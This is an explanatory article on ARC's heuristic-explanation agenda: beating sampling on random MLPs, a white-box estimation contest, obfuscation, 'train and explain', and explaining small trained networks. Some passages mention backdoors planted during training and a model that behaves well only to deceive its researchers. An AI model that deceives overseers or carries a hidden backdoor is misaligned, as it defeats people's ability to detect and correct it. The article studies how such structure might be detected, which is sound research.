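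Matrices with random entries of 0 and 1 are harder, because products that share entries tend to be 1 together. The estimator has to work out how the particular arrangement of 1s affects the total. ARC has an algorithm for this case, but says it still performs worse than sampling. The contrast shows that success on random instances is informative only if a fixed guess would have done worse.

### Wide random perceptrons

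The best-documented result is for wide multilayer perceptrons with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* considers networks with n neurons in each layer, L hidden layers and Gaussian inputs. The estimator receives the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output over the inputs. Most theoretical work on wide random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights, which describes typical networks but not any individual one.

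The method is cumulant propagation, which tracks cumulants up to some order K. At each layer, the estimator multiplies its cumulants by the weights, which is exact. It then replaces the activation function, such as ReLU, with a polynomial that fits it well for Gaussian inputs with the estimated mean and variance. This works in wide networks because each neuron sums many weakly related values. By the central limit theorem, the result is close to Gaussian, so the higher cumulants are small.

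For a fixed depth, the squared error is at most about n^−K. The slowest step of the basic algorithm takes about n^(K+1) operations. For K of 3 or more, a more compact way to store the cumulants reduces this to n^K. Sampling needs n^K runs to reach the same error, and each run takes about n² operations, so the total is n^(K+2).

The advantage depends on the tolerance, meaning the permitted squared error. If the tolerance is slightly below n^−(K−1), order K − 1 is no longer enough, and the estimator must do the full order-K computation for almost no gain in accuracy. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the compact version is faster than sampling by a factor of n when the tolerance is at most of order 1/n². For larger tolerances, it guarantees that the basic version matches sampling. The proof requires polynomial activation functions, a fixed depth and a tolerance that shrinks no faster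 than some fixed power of 1/n.

Getting the error down to n^−K required correcting the original 2022 method. Two different neurons typically have a covariance of about 1/√n, so a rough approximation of it does little harm in a wide network. But a neuron's covariance with itself, its variance, does not shrink with width, and neither does the error from approximating it the same way. The improved algorithm treats cumulants with repeated neurons separately. When K is odd, it also tracks one number that summarises the repeated cumulants of the next order. Without these two changes, the squared error stays about the same however wide the network is. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says its researchers found these details only because they were trying to beat sampling, which is some evidence that the benchmark is useful.

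The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers. Five random networks were enough for each setting, with about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. At width 256, the comparison for the same number of arithmetic operations was as follows:

| hidden layers | best cumulant methods against sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | squared error about 1,000 times lower |
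| 4 | squared error about 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Quasi-Monte Carlo, which chooses inputs that cover the space more evenly than random ones, improved on sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. GELU and tanh networks gave similar results to ReLU networks. For GELU and tanh, the algorithm calculates some one-variable averages by evaluating the activation function at 100 chosen points, a step that *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* describes as arguably not mechanistic.

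The advantage is greater for rare events. In one experiment, the final activation function returned 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was a small probability. The estimator used about as many operations as 5,695 random runs. For events with probabilities around 2 in a million, 100 times too rare for that many runs to detect reliably, its relative error was below 30%. It was more accurate than all the alternatives until events were nearly 10,000 times too rare for those runs to detect reliably. Beyond that, no method did much better than always returning 0.

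These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than time. On actual hardware, the algorithm beat sampling in networks with two hidden layers but often lost to it in deeper ones. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* attributes most of this to unoptimised code, which seems plausible because a small fraction of the operations took most of the time. The operation counts also assume an efficient way of storing symmetric cumulants that nobody had yet implemented.

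Depth is a more basic problem. The squared error is conjectured to be at most a constant times (L/n)^K, which grows with the depth L, and the experiments roughly agree. Sampling error, relative to the output variance, does not depend on depth. At low widths, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC responded to the problem of depth with a public contest, run with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants write an algorithm that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its neurons' average outputs within a fixed limit on operations. In the warm-up round, the networks had 8 hidden layers of width 256, a size at which ARC's own methods begin to perform poorly. ARC promised at least $100,000 in prizes for later rounds.

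Contestants may use any method, and AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* explicitly allows sampling and hybrids of sampling and analysis. ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. A win for sampling would count against that expectation, though not decisively, because the contestants might have missed a better mechanistic method.

The next round, Phase 1, uses much deeper networks. The contestant jamesrahenry reports in *predicting a network without running* (August 2026) that these have 32 layers of 256 neurons, and that the prizes are worth $50,000 in this phase and more than $150,000 over two phases. If ARC's conjectured scaling holds, going from 8 layers to 32 multiplies the bound on the squared error by 64 for K = 3. The organisers also revised how they count operations for Phase 1. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge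 is LIVE* says earlier submissions will be scored again if the counting rules change substantially.

Counting operations fairly has been hard in practice. ARC warned that contestants could cheat its counter, for example by changing numbers held in memory, and forbade this. It also encouraged them to use language models, partly to learn how well such models can improve an algorithm when given a clear score to optimise. As of October 2026, the organisers do not appear to have published final results, so it is unknown whether anyone has found a mechanistic method that beats sampling on deep networks.

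### What remains unsolved

ARC's theorem assumes that the width grows while the depth stays fixed. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling when the depth grows in proportion to the width. Narrow networks are also an open problem. If the width is fixed and the permitted error shrinks towards 0, the values are not close enough to Gaussian for the method's approximations to keep improving.

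The problem is also open for general deep Boolean circuits, and how they are drawn again matters a lot. If a random circuit on n bits behaves like a random function, returning 1/2 beats sampling until the number of runs approaches 2^n, so the problem is trivial. If the circuit has collapsed to a constant, one run gives the exact answer, whereas a mechanistic estimator has to deduce the constant from the gates. Useful test cases would have to lie between these extremes.

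The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than multilayer perceptrons. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so the random choices at different steps are not independent. Recurrent networks can also carry out any computation, given enough steps and memory. ARC thinks interesting structure is far more likely to arise in them by chance.

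The same difficulty is clearest for random computer programs. Suppose c is a random program of a fixed length, and M runs it for at most a million steps. According to the matching sampling principle, an estimator without advice can match sampling on average over these programs. Every program has some chance of being drawn, so as ε shrinks towards 0, the estimator's error has to shrink towards 0 for each of them. That includes the few programs with elaborate structure. Since the estimator has no advice about them, it would probably have to search for that structure itself.

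## Whether an explanation can be found

The computational no-coincidence conjecture claims only that suitable advice exists. Finding it may take far more work than checking it. Wu calls this the search problem for heuristic explanations and considers how much we can hope to achieve.

Prospect A is that an efficient algorithm can find an explanation for every coincidence. Wu thinks this is much too good to be true, because no structure, however complicated, could then stay hidden. Prospect B covers only the coincidences that somebody can produce efficiently. If producing a surprising circuit takes T steps of computation, finding the explanation should take a number of steps roughly proportional to T. Some circuits might still have explanations that nobody could find, but nobody would come across those circuits either. Prospect B would be enough for ARC's purposes, since developers use only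 a feasible amount of computation to train a network.

Wu compares Prospect B to Heuristica, one of five possible worlds described by the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo. In Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy for typical instances from any source that generates them efficiently. Most computer scientists doubt that we live in Heuristica, because they believe one-way functions exist.

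Pseudorandom generators show that an explanation can exist but be hard to find. Suppose a generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a 1,000-bit string. It has at most 2^128 possible outputs, so a random 1,000-bit string is one of them with probability at most 2^−872. Being an output is therefore an outrageous coincidence, and the seed explains it. Anyone can quickly produce such a string by picking a seed, but if the generator is secure, no fast algorithm can recover the seed from the string or otherwise distinguish the string from random ones. So if secure generators exist, Prospect B is false as a general claim, though it could still be true of a particular kind of coincidence, such as ARC's property of reversible circuits.

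### A circuit with a planted reason

Hilton's circuit always returns 1 because its lower half negates its upper half, and this is easy to see because the gates of the two halves match. A designer can remove the match. Let the upper half be (a AND b) OR c. By De Morgan's laws, its negation is (NOT a OR NOT b) AND NOT c, in which each gate has the opposite type to its counterpart. Distributing the AND gives

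(NOT a AND NOT c) OR (NOT b AND NOT c).

This computes the same function, but it has three gates instead of two and ends in an OR, like the upper half. Joining the two halves with an OR still gives a circuit that always returns 1, although mean propagation estimates its average output as only 0.79.

With three inputs, a reader can work out the reason from a table with eight rows. Now suppose the upper half is a random circuit with 100 inputs and 1,000 gates. To make the lower half, the designer negates the upper half and then makes a million small changes of this kind, ending up with 5,000 gates. The designer knows why the circuit always returns 1, and can prove it by listing the changes. Each change replaces a few gates with others that compute the same function, so a small truth table is enough to check it.

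The reader would have to reconstruct such a list, or find some other reason, from the finished gates. There are thousands of places to make each change, so trying every sequence is hopeless. Nobody can currently rule out a cleverer search, because the list is short and easy to check, and a proof that no fast search finds it would also prove P ≠ NP. But Prospect A requires a fast search for every circuit of this kind. So does Prospect B, because the designer needed only about a million steps to make the circuit.

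### What obfuscation can hide

Cryptographers have studied how well an algorithm can disguise a circuit. An obfuscator is an algorithm that rewrites a circuit while preserving its function. It achieves indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) if, for any two circuits of the same size that compute the same function, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from the output which of the two the obfuscator rewrote.

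Suppose we apply such an obfuscator to the circuit above and to a circuit of the same size that always returns 1 for a trivial reason, such as ending in x1 OR NOT x1. No fast algorithm can tell the two results apart, so a fast method that reads only the obfuscated circuit must give the same kinds of answers for both. It therefore cannot reliably report the original reason in each case.

The threat from iO depends on the belief that some search problems are hard, because the definition of iO alone does not guarantee that anything is hard to find. If P equalled NP, an obfuscator could meet this definition by always returning the smallest equivalent circuit, which would help someone trying to understand the circuit.

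Wu applies iO to ARC's property, that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. Under Prospect B, a verifier would not need advice about circuits that somebody can build efficiently, because it could find the explanation itself. Suppose a designer builds a circuit C0 with the property, perhaps by adding gates that treat inputs ending in n zeros separately. The verifier might detect a trace of those gates, but an obfuscator could turn C0 into an equivalent circuit C1 without the trace. Running C1 might not help either, because outputs ending in n zeros are too rare for sampling to reveal their absence. Wu concludes that a verifier could conceivably still recognise C1, but that this would require much more of the verifier.

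The argument needs slightly more than iO guarantees. iO makes the obfuscated versions of two equivalent circuits look alike, but it doesn't make an obfuscated circuit look like an ordinary one. If obfuscated circuits had a recognisable style, a verifier could pass Wu's test without finding any reason for a circuit's behaviour. It could accept every circuit in that style, since hardly any random circuits would have it. To prevent this, an obfuscator would have to return circuits that look random.

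Obfuscation also gives us less reason to hope that the difficult cases never arise in practice. Ilango and Lombardi (2025) argue that it can be a general way to turn worst-case hardness into average-case hardness. They prove a result of this kind for circuit satisfiability, assuming a strong form of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

### Disguising reversible circuits through small changes

In *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* (2024), Canetti, Chamon and colleagues proposed obfuscating reversible circuits using only small, random changes that preserve the function. They say that existing iO schemes with well-understood security need far too much time and space for practical use. Their method would output an ordinary list of gates on the same wires, which is closer to what Wu's argument needs.

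Canetti and colleagues use gates that either flip one wire or leave it alone, depending on the values of two others, so applying the same gate twice changes nothing. If we run a random circuit and then the same gates in reverse order, every input comes back unchanged. This is a planted coincidence, since a random circuit would almost never compute the identity. It is easy to explain when the gates are not disguised, because the two middle gates cancel, then the two on either side of them, and so on outwards. Canetti and colleagues make two separately disguised versions of the random circuit and join one to the reverse of the other. The builder still knows why the result is the identity, but a reader can no longer cancel the gates in pairs.

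They use these disguised identities to obfuscate any reversible circuit, in three stages:

1. To disguise a single gate, they generate identities until one happens to begin with that gate, and then delete it. The remaining gates must undo the deleted one, and since each gate undoes itself, they compute the same function as the deleted gate.
2. They replace every gate of the original circuit with a disguised version and join the pieces in order.
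3. They obfuscate the stretch around each join again, so that nobody can see where one piece ends and the next begins.

All of this depends on a method for disguising random circuits through small changes. The obvious changes are too easy to undo. With 100 wires, for example, at least 96% of random pairs of gates can swap places without affecting the function, but a reader can reverse any number of swaps by sorting the gates into a standard order. Canetti and colleagues therefore propose two phases. In the inflationary phase, they replace small groups of gates with slightly larger equivalent groups, which adds redundancy. In the kneading phase, they replace larger groups with equivalent groups of the same size, to spread the redundancy so widely that no short stretch of the circuit reveals it. They describe their security analysis as "far from rigorous".

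Even if the disguise for random circuits works, extending it to all circuits rests on two unproved assumptions. The first is Gowers's conjecture that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom. The second, split-circuit pseudorandomness, is that no fast algorithm can tell a single long random circuit for a function from one made by joining two long random circuits. The joined circuit starts from a circuit for the function, split into two parts, and a random circuit R. One of the two long circuits is drawn at random to compute the first part followed by R, and the other to compute the reverse of R followed by the second part. R and its reverse cancel, so the joined circuit computes the original function. Canetti and colleagues warn that this second assumption may be impossible to refute efficiently even if it is false, because nobody knows how to sample the circuits it describes.

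Later work has built on this assumption without testing it. *How to Encrypt with Random Reversible Circuits* (Canetti, Luo and Zhang, 2026) uses it to show that random reversible circuits have a property that could support public-key encryption. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) discusses the approach for quantum circuits, but gives no concrete scheme that satisfies the local-mixing assumptions.

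Canetti and colleagues also observe that a short sequence of small changes probably does not connect every pair of equivalent circuits of the same size. If it did, the sequence would be a short proof of equivalence, and NP would equal coNP. The designer in the earlier example can list the changes only because the designer made the circuit by applying them. There might be no such list for two equivalent circuits from unrelated sources.

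### Recording structure as it is added

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that obfuscated weights would make analysis of a finished network hopeless in the worst case. It plans to build the explanation during training instead, recording each piece of structure as it enters the weights. The explanation could start out empty, because a randomly initialised network has nothing to explain, and grow with each training step. Wu adds that someone who sees the whole computation might spot the step that generated a secret key and planted a backdoor. Wu hopes that gradient descent can't plant a complete backdoor in one step, because it follows local improvements, but has no proof.

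ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives an argument that finding an explanation might be feasible. Suppose that explanations are no longer than the models they explain. If developers found a model by random search, then a random search for its explanation would take at most as long. For example, Hilton's circuit has a 23-bit explanation. There are about 8.4 million strings of 23 bits, and it would take about as many random draws to produce a circuit with the pattern that the explanation describes. But Hilton wrote down the negation directly instead of searching, which took a few dozen operations, and an explainer with a similar amount of time would have to recognize what he did.

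For local search, ARC makes the same argument one step at a time. A program might try 1,000 random changes to a circuit, keep the one that most increases its average output, and repeat. Each step selects one of 1,000 options, which takes about 10 bits to specify. If the explanation also needs only about 10 new bits per step, the explainer can search for them in about as many attempts as the program made.

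However, the reason for an improvement can be more complicated than the change that caused it. ARC's example is the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. The rules might take 200 bits to state, while a regularity in the grid depends on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC answers that such a pattern matters only if it often arises by chance during the simulation, so a search with as much computation as the simulation should find it. At the time, ARC called finding explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk in its plan. It had no strong argument that the search was feasible in the worst case, but also no convincing counterexample.

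### The "train and explain" principle

The Alignment Research Center has since built this idea into the matching sampling principle. A training algorithm T takes a random seed s and returns parameters θ = T(s). The seed contains all the random choices made during training. An explaining algorithm E takes the same seed and returns the advice π = E(s). The principle is that every T has an E that produces good enough advice in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The conditions on the estimator G are the same as before, except that the comparison with sampling now averages over seeds as well as contexts.

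Since the explaining algorithm E has the seed, it can rerun training and inspect every step, which already takes as long as T. If E takes no longer than T overall, explaining a model doubles the computation needed to produce it, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. The version without training is the special case in which both T and E have unlimited time.

This deals with the disguised circuit easily. T draws the upper half, negates it to produce the lower half, and makes the million changes. E reruns T and traces how the lower half was made. Obfuscating the circuit doesn't help the designer, because rerunning T also gives E the circuit as it was before obfuscation.

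The principle does not provide a way to find E, though. Suppose that T ignores its seed and prints a fixed, obfuscated circuit stored in its code. A suitable E could print fixed advice about that circuit, but whoever writes E would have to find the advice first. The principle therefore moves the search from the parameters to the training algorithm. This is progress when T is a short program that people wrote and understand, such as gradient descent from random weights, but it helps much less when training starts from a model of unknown origin.

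ARC has tried the principle on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and gradient descent trains only the second. Cumulant propagation is not expected to work here, because training can make high-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead expresses the cumulants of the network's final value as an infinite sum built from tables of coefficients. It believes E could learn these tables during training, but in 2025 ARC was still looking for an efficient way to approximate the sum.

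Wu proposes relaxing the standard for explanations as well. Prospect C is that, given a trained network and the record of its training, we can efficiently find an explanation that is "epistemically competitive" with the network. Such an explanation covers all the structure the network relies on to achieve its goals, but may omit structure that arose by accident. Suppose part of a network returns 1 with some small probability that is hard to calculate, and training never meaningfully changed that part. The network probably does not rely on the exact probability, so a rough guess should be good enough. Wu says any hope of using heuristic arguments against the worst alignment failures depends on Prospect C.

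In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi doubted that an explainer could reliably explain deception, even when deception had no effect on performance, without also spending effort on countless other irrelevant details. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the current plan doesn't require the explainer to choose which details to explain. Under that plan, the advice should cover all the structure that training adds, and the estimator should handle unstructured details by computing for longer. The researcher admitted that this makes the overall agenda look a lot more ambitious.

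### Whether anyone must be able to check the advice

With the disguised circuit, G would also have too little time to read a list of a million changes. At a tolerance of 0.1, it has about as much time as 100 runs of the circuit take, or 600,000 gate evaluations. E would have to shorten the list, perhaps to the single statement that the lower half negates the upper half, and G would have to accept this without checking it.

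ARC thinks this is acceptable. The principle already requires the estimates to be accurate on average over training runs, so an E that often gave false advice would not satisfy it. But if E were badly wrong about only one training run in a million, the average error would hardly change.

ARC's other reason is that some useful advice takes a lot of computation to check. Suppose that T generates a million random circuits, each of which depends on only ten input bits and otherwise behaves like a random function. T runs every circuit on all 1,024 combinations of its input bits and keeps the one with the highest average output. Most of the averages will be close to 0.5, but the highest of a million will be near 0.576.

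If G receives this circuit without a warning, it checks 100 cases and assigns 1/2 to the other 924. Its estimate is about 0.507, an error of nearly 0.07. This is worse than a sampler with 100 runs, which would typically be off by about 0.05. The circuit has no further structure for E to point out, so E can only report that T picked the most extreme of a million circuits, and G has to take this as given. If G does, it can start from 0.576 and will typically be within about 0.004 of the truth.

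ARC has qualified its claim that advice should describe structure and leave randomness to the estimator. It now says that advice should mention randomness that the training process selected, but not randomness that arose by accident. It applies the same reasoning to the version without training, where we can imagine that an all-knowing adversary picked the worst parameters.

A version with checkable advice is possible, but ARC would then allow G to run |θ| times as long, where |θ| is the length of the parameters in bits. There are 2^|θ| possible parameter settings. If each gave an unrelated random function, the most extreme average would be about √|θ| standard deviations from the expected value, ignoring a constant factor. The squared error would then be |θ| times larger, so G would need about |θ| times as many runs to bring it back down. ARC does not expect this to be feasible for real networks,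 where |θ| may be in the billions or more.

### Structure as compression

It is also unclear what language the advice should use. ARC's best guess is some form of compression. How far a string can be compressed is usually measured by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A very short program can output a million zeros, but a typical random string of that length has no program much shorter than itself.

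Any surprising property of a circuit lowers its Kolmogorov complexity. If only one circuit in 2^k has the property, a program can list the circuits that have it and output the one at a given position. The position takes k fewer bits to write than the circuit, so the saving is k bits minus the length of the program. But this program may have to run every possible circuit on every input, and it explains nothing because it only restates the property.

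Kolmogorov complexity also does not measure structure, since it is highest for random strings, which have no structure to explain. Sophistication avoids this by counting only the length of the program that specifies a set in which the string is typical. For a random string, the set can contain all strings of the same length, so the program is very short. If the set is right, an estimator that works on its typical members should also work on the string, so compression would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one.

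Neither quantity is computable, because no algorithm can determine what every short program will eventually output. Researchers therefore use versions that count only programs that finish within a time limit.

Writing out the disguised circuit's 6,001 gates takes about 175,000 bits. If a generator with a 256-bit seed supplied all the random choices, the seed and the construction procedure might fit into a few thousand bits, but a program would have to carry out a million changes to recover the gates. A limit of 100,000 steps would therefore rule out this short description.

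ARC discusses a similar trade-off for AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself, without a training set. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, but recovering them this way means repeating the training. ARC suggests that good advice might be a sequence of programs, from a short, slow one to longer, faster ones.

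This resembles "train and explain", where T and its seed are already a short program that outputs the parameters. Mike Winer, who wrote this account for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026, says ARC does not fully understand the connection. He says many of his thoughts on identifying structure are half-baked because ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial case. He writes that good toy examples would be a huge win, while continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

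The circuits in this section suggest why such an example is hard to find. Hilton's circuit is too easy to explain without its disguise. If the disguise is perfect, explaining the circuit may be impossible without a record of its construction, but it is easy with one, because the designer knew the reason from the start. The circuit built by repeatedly keeping the best of 1,000 random changes is a better test, because its record shows which changes raised the average output, but nobody involved ever knew why they did.

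## What a random circuit can show about a trained network

ARC studies random circuits because it hopes to explain trained networks. The argument that connects the two has five premises:

1. A trained network's low loss is far too unlikely to be luck, even allowing for the roughly 2^N functions that a network with N bits of weights could compute.
2. Anything so unlikely has a reason in the structure of the network.
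3. That reason can be written compactly.
4. An algorithm can find the reason while the network trains.
5. An estimator can use the reason to predict how the network will behave.

The Alignment Research Center argues directly for the first two premises, and its plans for using explanations depend on the other three. Work on random circuits mainly addresses whether a reason exists, while most of the evidence about finding and using reasons comes from small trained networks.

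### How unlikely low loss is

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts from the observation that a trained network has a far lower loss on its training data than a random network does. We can check whether luck could explain this using a network from ARC's AlgZoo collection. The network has 432 parameters, takes ten random numbers as input and outputs the position of the second-largest. ARC reports that it is right 95.3% of the time. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the weights take 13,824 bits, so there are at most 2^13,824 such networks. A random guess is right 10% of the time, so the chance of guessing 95.3% of m positions correctly is about 2^(−2.9m), or about 2^−29,000 for 10,000 inputs. Among all 2^13,824 networks, the expected number that would do this well by luck is therefore about 2^−15,000.

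This calculation accounts for the fact that training selects a network instead of drawing one at random. Selecting one network out of 2^13,824 can explain at most 13,824 bits of surprise. If a network has memorised 1,000 random yes-or-no labels, its low loss on them amounts to only about 1,000 bits, so selection is enough to explain it. The premise therefore holds only for networks that do well on far more data than their weights could store.

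The calculation also treats the network's answers as independent guesses, which can greatly overstate how surprising they are. In Hilton's layout, 4.9% of random circuits always return TRUE, but if their outputs were independent, the probability would be 1 in 2^256. The outputs of random networks can depart from independence in a similar way, and *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) works out when they do.

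Dunbar and Aaronson follow two inputs through a wide network with random weights and calculate the correlation between the network's internal values for the two inputs at each layer. With ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 rises to about 0.81 after five layers, so the network treats different inputs increasingly alike. Subtracting a constant from ReLU, so that its average on Gaussian inputs is zero, makes the correlation fall to about 0.18. They show that the outputs approach independence with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has this zero average. Their analysis leaves out some small corrections for finite width, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with depth.

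One proposal is to replace the reversible circuits in the no-coincidence conjecture with neural networks that have random, real-valued weights. The rare property would be that no input in a given set makes every output negative. This would remove one difference between the conjecture and ARC's goal, because the conjecture would then be about neural networks. But the weights would still be random, and nobody would train a network to have this property.

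### Whether the reason lies inside the network

Nobody has proved the computational no-coincidence conjecture, so this premise could still fail for random circuits, which do not currently provide evidence that it is true.

The conjecture also concerns a single yes-or-no property, and its verifier only has to accept or reject a circuit. The verifier can accept a circuit because a third of its wires are unused, even though such a circuit has only a 37% chance of having the property. A comparable explanation of the AlgZoo network might show that an accuracy of 95.3% was possible without showing why it was not 80%.

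ARC's belief that trained networks have explanations rests on a broader belief that all surprising mathematical structure has an explanation, so a counterexample elsewhere in mathematics would also matter. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi names the Hadamard conjecture as the most worrying candidate. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it.

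These matrices are surprising under the presumption of independence. Two random rows of length 100 agree in exactly half their positions with probability about 0.08. A matrix with 100 rows has 4,950 pairs of rows, so if the pairs were independent, all of them would meet this condition with probability about 2^−18,000. There are only 2^10,000 matrices of this size, so we would expect none to meet it. Yet mathematicians know how to construct one, and they have constructions for many other sizes, but no known explanation covers every multiple of 4. Matolcsi says that ARC is now more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that nobody has found, and calls this an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

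A trained network raises a further problem, because the reasons for some of its behaviour lie outside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, completes "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason involves an election and the history that led up to it, none of which is in the weights. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities and argues that an explanation has to take them as given. But it is hard to decide which regularities to accept this way. If researchers also take it as given that a model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, their explanation will miss a model that behaves well only to deceive them.

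Random circuits can't help answer this question, because their inputs are uniformly random bits that don't reflect an outside world. If a second network turned random bits into realistic prompts for a language model, the combined system would be a computation on random bits, as a circuit is. But the second network would have to be trained on real data, so its weights would contain the same empirical regularities. In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, an ARC researcher conceded that no realistic alignment application can avoid the question.

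Another ARC researcher gave a more optimistic answer in 2026. ARC had previously imagined treating some logical facts, such as how much a queen is worth in chess, as brute facts. It now aims to explain everything within a purely computational system, and to take facts as given only when they concern data from an unknown source. Among those, it would prefer simple facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack", which a small set of parameters represents. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts should exclude it. This criterion is reasonable, but ARC has not tested it yet.

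### How short the reason is

Even a proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would not show that explanations are short enough to use, because the conjecture allows advice of any polynomial length. If advice grew with the square of the network's size, the advice for a network with a trillion parameters would have about 10^24 parts. ARC hopes for advice roughly the same size as the network, which its matching sampling principle requires.

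AlgZoo tests this hope on trained networks. The three networks that ARC describes in detail are recurrent, and each learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence:

| parameters | numbers in the sequence | accuracy | explanation | best hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | complete | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less complete | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial | 99%, with more neurons |

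The smallest network compares two numbers, x0 and x1. It produces a score for each position, and the difference between the scores has the form a0x0 − a1x1, where a0 and a1 are positive. The values of these coefficients depend on which of six regions of the plane the input falls in. In four of them, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the network is right. The other two contain the cases where x0 and x1 are almost equal, so the coefficients there have to be almost equal too. They agree to within about one part in 2,048, which implies an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

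ARC estimates the total surprise of this explanation at about 40 bits. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights accounts for 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four regions for 4, and the close agreement in the other two regions for 22. Ten 32-bit weights occupy 320 bits, so the explanation doesn't use most of the detail in the weights. ARC's test for a full understanding is whether the surprise matches the amount of selection that training applied, and it thinks 40 bits plausibly does.

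Checking every region works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and its estimate of the accuracy was about as good as one from sampling with the same amount of computation.

In the 432-parameter network, ARC identified the roles of five of the 16 hidden neurons. One approximately stores the largest number seen up to the previous step, and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others compute the largest number with one position left out. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a better network by hand. However, most of the remaining neurons in the trained network have dense connections that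 do not fit the pattern, and ARC had no good way to handle the errors in its approximations.

Knowing roughly how the 432-parameter network works has not produced an estimate of its accuracy that is competitive with sampling. An estimate from 10,000 runs would typically be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough, and suggests testing any proposed method on many noisy copies of the network to rule out a lucky guess. In the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still describes matching sampling on it as surprisingly difficult.

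Other researchers have had more success finding compact descriptions of small trained networks. Bakalova (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, describes rewriting small transformers as short, readable programs. These transformers had learned simple tasks well enough to handle longer inputs than they were trained on, so they were more likely than most to contain a simple algorithm. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that three one-layer transformers, trained on the same task from different random starting weights, came to rely on a shared low-dimensional part of their internal values. A short description seems more likely to exist when training reaches the same result from different starting weights.

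These descriptions may not meet ARC's standard, because a program can reproduce what a network usually does without predicting how often the network fails. ARC does not need a description that people can read, and it does not assume that features take any convenient form in the network's internal values. A network that researchers cannot understand is therefore not a counterexample to ARC's claim, but this also makes the claim harder to test.

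Training networks to compute the same functions as randomly drawn circuits would connect the two lines of work more closely, because researchers would know one correct description of each function in advance. But many circuits compute the same function, so a network could learn it perfectly without containing anything that resembles the original circuit. It would therefore be fairer to judge an explanation of the network by whether it predicts the network's errors than by whether it matches the circuit.

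### Finding the reason during training

A randomly drawn circuit has no training history, so results on random circuits provide no evidence about whether an algorithm can build an explanation as a network trains. The conjecture's verifier would not be much help in the search for an explanation either, because it outputs only yes or no, and the output stays "no" until the search finds acceptable advice. ARC has argued that once we have a formal definition of an explanation and a way to verify one, finding it becomes a search problem with an objective that is easy to compute. But a search that improves its advice gradually, the way training improves a network, also needs an objective that changes gradually.

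The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) most serious attempt at explaining trained weights is its work on a network with one wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and the second is trained. ARC requires the estimator to match sampling for every possible setting of the second layer, on average over the random first layer.

ARC approximates the value that enters the final activation function with a polynomial in the inputs, then groups the polynomial's coefficients into tables by degree. With n0 inputs, the table for degree d has n0^d entries. When the terms are written as Hermite polynomials, the variance of the approximated value is a weighted sum of the squared coefficients. Higher cumulants involve products of three or more coefficients, summed over all the ways to connect the tables.

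With 10 inputs, the tables up to degree 4 contain 11,110 numbers. A hidden layer of 100,000 neurons has 100,000 trained weights, so advice about as long as the list of weights can hold all of these tables. More generally, ARC finds that the advice can hold every table needed as long as sampling is allowed fewer runs than there are hidden neurons.

If the hidden layer is extremely wide compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to add up the products by brute force. For merely large hidden layers, ARC was still looking for ways to recognise and skip the products that contribute almost nothing. It also did not know whether the finished algorithm would be faster or slower than sampling in practice. Even a complete solution would leave the first layer untrained, so it would not show how to follow structure that builds up across several trained layers.

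Matolcsi doubts that the search could be directed at the right things in a large model. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better by most standards. But an algorithm rewarded for finding it might use its whole budget rediscovering physics the model never learned, and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety.

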